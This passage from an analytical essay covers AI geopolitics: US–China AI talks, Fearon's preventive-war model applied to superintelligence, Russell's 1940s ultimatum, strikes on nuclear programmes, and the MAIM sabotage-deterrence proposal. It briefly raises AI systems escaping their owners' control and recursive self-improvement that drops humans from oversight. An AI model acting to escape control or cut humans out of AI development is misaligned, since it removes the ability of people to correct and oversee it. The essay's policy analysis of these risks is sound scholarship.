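Both governments also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar common interest when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Sharing methods for testing models would fit this aim and require much less openness than inspecting each other's laboratories.

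The talks are probably already close to their limit. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that a country in the lead should not open up its technology to its rival. Two months later he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States had to stay ahead. The American government tightened its controls on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting.

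Nothing the two leaders agreed to in 2026 required either country to give up a capability or admit an inspector. The next steps would require larger concessions. A register might reveal military sites, and a limit on training would end the American hope of pulling further ahead. China would also have reason to refuse, since MIRI's draft would let Americans keep using their existing models and China might have to accept second place for decades.

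The pessimistic case is stronger for limits on how capable AI may become than for agreements on incidents, testing and criminals. An American president who believes in winning the race has little reason to accept a limit, but both sides could gain from the other agreements without slowing down. A serious accident or a Chinese breakthrough might change the American position. Scher and colleagues think leaders would act if they understood the danger, but the leaders of 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima and still could not agree on how to control nuclear weapons.

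Waiting for an accident would also make an agreement harder to verify. Companies are making more AI chips every year, and some will end up where inspectors would have trouble finding them. Unless progress in algorithms stops, a secret project will need fewer chips.

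## War, threats and sabotage as means of control

If a rival refuses to limit a dangerous technology, a state can try to stop the rival by threatening war, or by sabotaging or bombing its programme. Some writers have wanted to use such threats to found a world government. The target may fight back, and fear of what a rival will be able to do later can also start a war that neither side wants.

### Why a coming shift in power can cause a war

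War is wasteful, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer to divide what they are disputing accordingly, without fighting. Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes can't. If one state is growing stronger, it will later be able to demand a larger share, and no authority above states can hold it to the original division. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

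Suppose two states share something worth 1 a year, such as the income from a disputed region. The winner of a war would keep all of it forever, but the war would cost each side *c* a year. One state is declining, and would win a war started this year with probability *p1* and a war started later with probability *p2*. The discount factor *d* is what a benefit of 1 next year is worth today.

If the declining state fights now, it gets *p1* − *c* a year on average. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state could get 1 − *p2* − *c* a year by fighting and won't settle for less, so at most *p2* + *c* is left for the declining state. Adding up all future years, the declining state fights if

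(*p1* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *d*(*p2* + *c*)/(1 − *d*).

The first two rows below use *p1* = 0.6, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9. In the other two, a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which it could win for certain and at no cost.

| What the declining state expects | Value of war now | Value of the best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning falls to 50% | 5 | 6.4 | Peace |
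| Its chance of winning falls to 10% | 5 | 2.8 | War |
| Its rival gains a decisive advantage | 5 | 1 | War |
| The same, but war now costs 0.55 a year | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

In the second row, both sides do worse by fighting than they would under a permanent split of 60 to 40. War is worth 5 to the declining state and 3 to the rising state, while the split would be worth 6 and 4. But a year later the rising state could get 0.8 a year by going to war, so it would no longer accept 0.4.

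The formula is a simple case of a general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006). Bargaining can break down when power shifts far and fast enough, because the side that is weak today can't credibly promise its rival a large enough share of future benefits to make up for losing the chance to fight now. With these numbers, the declining state fights if its chance of winning is about to fall below 34 percent.

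War is more likely in Fearon's own model, because the rising state later takes all it can and leaves its rival just enough to prevent a war. Even the fall to 50 percent then leads to war, since peace is worth only 4.6. Whether there is a war now can therefore depend on how generous the rising state will be later, which it can't guarantee.

A declining state may start a preventive war even if it does not expect to be invaded. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, although Russia might never have attacked Germany. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia would have gained by promising restraint if the promise had prevented a war, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". A rising state can sometimes give away part of its new strength instead. European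 powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to start a preventive war.

### A rival close to a decisive advantage

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could then not punish it for breaking its promises. In the model, a state facing such a rival prefers war unless war would cost it at least half of everything at stake.

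A nuclear war would cost more than that, which is why the last row ends in peace. Fearon himself doubts that AI will change this. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a country with AGI can hardly ever be sure of escaping nuclear retaliation. An enemy could smuggle bombs into its cities or deliver them another way. A nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI would therefore remain dangerous to invade and could resist demands that threatened its vital interests. On this view *p2* never gets close to zero, and a preventive attack would be both disastrous and unnecessary.

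Fearon is probably right about AI that is only as capable as people, but we can be less confident about superintelligence, because nobody knows what it could invent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also point out that a mistaken fear can cause a war as easily as a justified one.

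Preventive war seems unlikely for now, since most leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and leaders who saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. The dispute over Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, could also lead to an unintended war between the United States and China.

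The two sides might also disagree about how strong each of them is. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because proving its strength would have meant revealing its plans. A country with a secret breakthrough in AI would have the same difficulty. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not how good the models inside it are.

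Uncertainty can also prevent war. Suppose the declining state thinks its rival's lead will either prove decisive, which would make peace worth 1, or hardly matter, which would make peace worth 6.4. War is still worth 5. The declining state then attacks only if it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above 26 percent. The leading country could therefore avoid war by keeping its rival's estimate below that level, without proving that it was harmless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how the United States might credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries. Reassuring them would take great political effort and technical breakthroughs if they were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, but weaker assurances might be enough to prevent a war if they had doubts.

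A country could try to reassure its rivals by building an AI system that refuses to help it disempower them. But its owners could retrain the system, so rivals would need a way to check that they hadn't. Even then, a government that trusted American intentions could still attack because it expected the Americans to lose control of their AI.

### The case for an ultimatum

Some people have seen a temporary advantage as a chance to impose order. The best known is Bertrand Russell. In a 1945 essay on the atomic bomb, he hoped that a single dominant power would keep the peace. Over the next three years, while only the United States had atomic bombs, he wanted the West to use that monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons, or even a world government.

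His reasoning was close to that of Fearon's declining state. In an October 1947 lecture in Amsterdam, reported by the New Zealand news agency NZPA, he said he expected the Soviet Union to make new demands once it had a store of atomic bombs. If war came after that, he said, Soviet troops would occupy the western part of the Continent and the Americans would bomb it, so that nothing would remain of Western Europe "except as a site for a few military outposts".

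Scholars still disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, says he did not, because the threat he proposed was meant to prevent war by making the Soviet Union give way. Perkins (1994) describes the same position as conditional advocacy of war: the West ought to fight unless the Soviets agreed, under threat of war, to international controls. In a later reply, Perkins wrote that he essentially agreed with Blitz and didn't much care whether anyone called this "a form of preventive war".

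Russell made the dispute worse by misremembering what he had said. For some years he denied having supported a preventive war, but when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996). Blitz thinks these later statements were inaccurate and made it look as though Russell had something to hide. People at the time had also understood him to want a war. Cambridge University's Labour Club, of which he was president, voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his views (Bone, *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*).

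Whether Russell was threatening war or planning it matters more for judging his character than for judging his policy. A threat of war works only if the other side believes it, and the easiest way to be believed is to mean it. In a private letter in 1948, Russell accepted that a war would devastate Western Europe and wrote that it would still be worthwhile. If the Soviet Union had not given in, his policy would have led either to the war it was supposed to prevent or to an embarrassing retreat.

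Stalin would probably have refused, because he was determined to have a bomb and the United States still had too few to be sure of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union. He would also have had good reason to distrust the offer. Once the Soviet Union had opened its laboratories and given up its programme, nothing would have stopped the West from issuing another ultimatum, so the Soviet Union would have faced a worse commitment problem than the one the threat solved for the West.

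Events also turned out better than Russell expected. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949 but did not overrun Western Europe, partly because the United States kept building bombs and joined NATO. The decline he feared was real but much smaller than he thought. He had changed his mind by the mid-1950s, after both countries developed hydrogen bombs, and he spent much of the rest of his life campaigning for disarmament.

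### Burnham's empire and Bostrom's superpower

In 1947, James Burnham thought the alternative to destruction was a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and he wanted the United States to build it before the Soviet Union could. Jebari and Adler place him among the "nuclear one-worlders", who argued that even a small state with nuclear weapons could destroy a large one, and that this made sovereignty less valuable for every state and submission to a common power more attractive.

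The argument explains why states might accept a common authority, but not why they would accept an American one. Nuclear weapons also make states much harder to conquer. The Soviet Union used its bombs to avoid coming under another state's control, and North Korea has done the same on a smaller scale.

Bostrom writes in his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically" be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. Some of its means might be illegitimate. He doesn't recommend this, and he says there may be other reasons to want a legitimate authority.

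A superpower like that might never need to fight, because nobody could resist it. The risk of war would come earlier, when other states saw it approaching dominance and had to decide whether to stop it while they still could (the third row of the table). A superpower could reach dominance safely only if its rivals trusted it, failed to notice in time, or had nuclear deterrents that made them feel secure.

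### What attacks on weapons programmes have done

Governments have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes several times, and the results are the closest evidence of what force could do to a rival's AI programme.

| Attack | What the attackers hit | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Osirak, a reactor that was not yet running | Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium |
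| American-led invasion of Iraq, March 2003 | The whole country | Iraq had already ended its nuclear programme in 1991 |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | A secret reactor that was nearly finished | Syria cleared the site and did not rebuild |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and leading scientists | A delay of months or years; inspectors lost track of the uranium |

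The attack on Osirak was long the standard example of a successful strike. Iraq lost its reactor and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that the attack had increased the danger. Before it, Iraq's work towards a bomb was drifting and lacked firm political support, and foreign engineers and inspectors would have made the reactor difficult to misuse. In response to the attack, Saddam Hussein funded a determined programme that inspectors did not find. Nobody can know whether he would have committed himself to a bomb anyway.

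Iraq's secret nuclear programme was hard to bomb because American planners did not know where most of it was. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, they had two nuclear sites on their target list. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors with the right to search the country found about twenty, and they got rid of far more of the programme than the bombing had.

Syria is a better example of success. It had one reactor, built with North Korean help, which it could not easily replace. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack for more than ten years. This let the Syrian government avoid embarrassment by denying that it had lost anything important, and it did not retaliate.

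Iran was a much harder target because it had its own scientists and could make its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. The agreement Iran signed in 2015 held it back for longer by capping enrichment at 3.67 percent and letting inspectors check. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 percent used in weapons.

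Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. President Trump said the attack had obliterated them. An early American intelligence report estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The two countries attacked Iran again in 2026. The second campaign may have had other aims too, but it suggests that the first had not resolved the nuclear dispute. It is too early to tell whether Iran's leaders will conclude that a bomb is too dangerous to pursue or that they can't be safe without one.

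The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the harm that acting on bad intelligence can do. The United States overthrew a government to remove weapons that no longer existed, and the war and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians. The invasion's effect on other countries was mixed. Libya gave up its weapons programmes nine months later, perhaps partly from fear. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

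In a 2011 review of attacks on nuclear facilities, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann found that some had delayed the target's programme, but they doubted that future attacks would work as well. Later cases seem to fit that assessment. Attacks can destroy buildings and equipment, but they leave much of the knowledge intact and may strengthen the motive to use it. They work best against a weak country with one known site and foreign suppliers, a description that is very far from fitting China or the United States.

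AI differs from uranium in some ways that make attacks more damaging and others that make them less so. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips contains about $3 billion worth of chips at 2025 prices, and they would be hard to replace because so few factories can make them. But the owner could keep copies of a finished model elsewhere, and these would survive the destruction of the data centre.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

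*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to use the threat of sabotage without a war. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the company Scale AI. They call the proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, if one country makes a bid for superintelligence, others will disable its project, and because every country knows this, none will try.

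Sabotage could begin with spying and covert damage to a training run. If that failed, a country could turn to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way and also recommend it. A superpower can't accept a rival's superintelligence, because it would be in mortal danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. A secret American crash programme, which some people in Washington have wanted, would therefore typically end in extreme escalation.

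IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, all of which must be true for deterrence to work: China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, China is willing to sabotage the American project, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. To use invented numbers, if each claim had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be only about 34 percent. An argument can therefore sound convincing at every step and still have a conclusion that is probably wrong.

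A country can sabotage only the AI projects it can detect. Large data centres are visible from space, and spies and poor security at AI companies could reveal much of the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, partly by AI systems that could report violations without revealing other secrets. Such inspections would make MAIM more stable, but a country willing to admit inspectors would already be close to accepting an arms control agreement.

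It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about a "recursion", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that people drop out of the process. During the Cold War everyone could recognize a nuclear attack, but a recursion might begin gradually. Rendall and colleagues think that using AI agents to write code for AI may already be an early stage of it. If countries draw the line for an attack too early, they would have to attack ordinary companies, but if they wait too long, the system might be beyond sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments should tell each other in advance which projects they consider threatening and how they would respond. This would help, though a government might not want to reveal how far its rival could go without being attacked.

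A threat of sabotage that works against today's data centres could also push countries to develop AI in ways that nobody can monitor. They could bury their data centres or spread training over many smaller sites. Digging takes years, and a rival would probably notice and might attack before the work was finished. Spreading out training is more worrying, because better methods are already reducing the need for one large site.

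Escalation is the hardest problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest limiting it by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and by agreeing on the order of responses, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. An agreed order might still break down. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the Perry World House volume that automated systems could respond to each other faster than leaders could intervene. He also points out that Cold War deterrence stabilised only after years of diplomacy and military talks, while AI can change the strategic situation in weeks.

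MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence. Submarines that survive a nuclear attack can still retaliate, so neither side has to act first. Under MAIM, a country has to carry out its threat of sabotage before its rival succeeds, and the rival's improving AI might help it defend its networks. The country that is behind would then have less and less time to act, which is the problem that leads to war in Fearon's model. Its sabotage would also have to succeed again every time the rival rebuilt.

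Still, even an unreliable threat can have some effect. A government that saw even a small chance of losing its data centres, or of starting a nuclear war, might decide against a secret crash programme. But it would have much less reason to stop the gradual progress of ordinary companies, which is how AI has advanced so far.

Other researchers would rather make a sudden breakthrough less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on surviving whatever happens, by making its AI systems harder to disrupt and preparing to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. A country that expected to survive its rival's success would have a higher *p2* and less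 reason to attack. This approach is less provocative than sabotage, but it does little to protect anyone from an AI system that escapes its owner's control.

### Creating an order and upholding one

Force can impose a rule that the target never accepted, or enforce one that it accepted and then broke. Russell's ultimatum and Burnham's empire are of the first kind, like unions made by conquest, because the Soviet Union would have had to submit to someone else's terms. The punishments in the Baruch Plan and MIRI's draft treaty are closer to the second, since they would mostly fall on members that had broken rules they agreed to. Brundage makes the same distinction for AI. A threat against a country that violates agreed safety standards is based on a known rule, whereas preemptive strikes become likely partly because no such rule exists.

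The difference between an agreed rule and an ultimatum affects risk as well as legitimacy. A country that knows the rule can avoid an attack by obeying it, and other countries have less reason to fear that they will be next. The target of an ultimatum has to wonder what the stronger side will demand once it has given in. An agreed rule with good inspections also reduces the commitment problem. If inspectors catch a violation early, power has hardly shifted, so other countries can respond at first with measures much milder than war. Brundage suggests cutting off chips, imposing tariffs or embargoes, and keeping military threats for extreme cases such as removing human oversight from dangerous AI research.

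The Security Council authorized the 1991 war over Kuwait, and the ceasefire terms gave inspectors the authority to dismantle Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq accepted those terms only because it had lost, but they were known and limited. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it said it was enforcing the same terms, although it could not get the Council to authorize the invasion. Several close allies refused to take part, and the aim had grown from disarming the government to replacing it.

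Many cases fall between enforcing an agreed rule and creating an order by force. On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran had accepted the rule, but it had not agreed that Israel, which has never joined the treaty and has nuclear weapons of its own, could enforce it by bombing. The same problem would arise if members of an AI agreement attacked a country that had never signed it. Even if they were right that the country's AI project endangered everyone, they would be imposing an order on it by force.

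A treaty doesn't make it safe to fight a nuclear power, however. If China or the United States broke an AI treaty and ignored every milder penalty, the other members would have to choose between a terrible war and an uncertain peace, just as they would without a treaty. The treaty could only make that choice less likely to arise and give them more time before it did.
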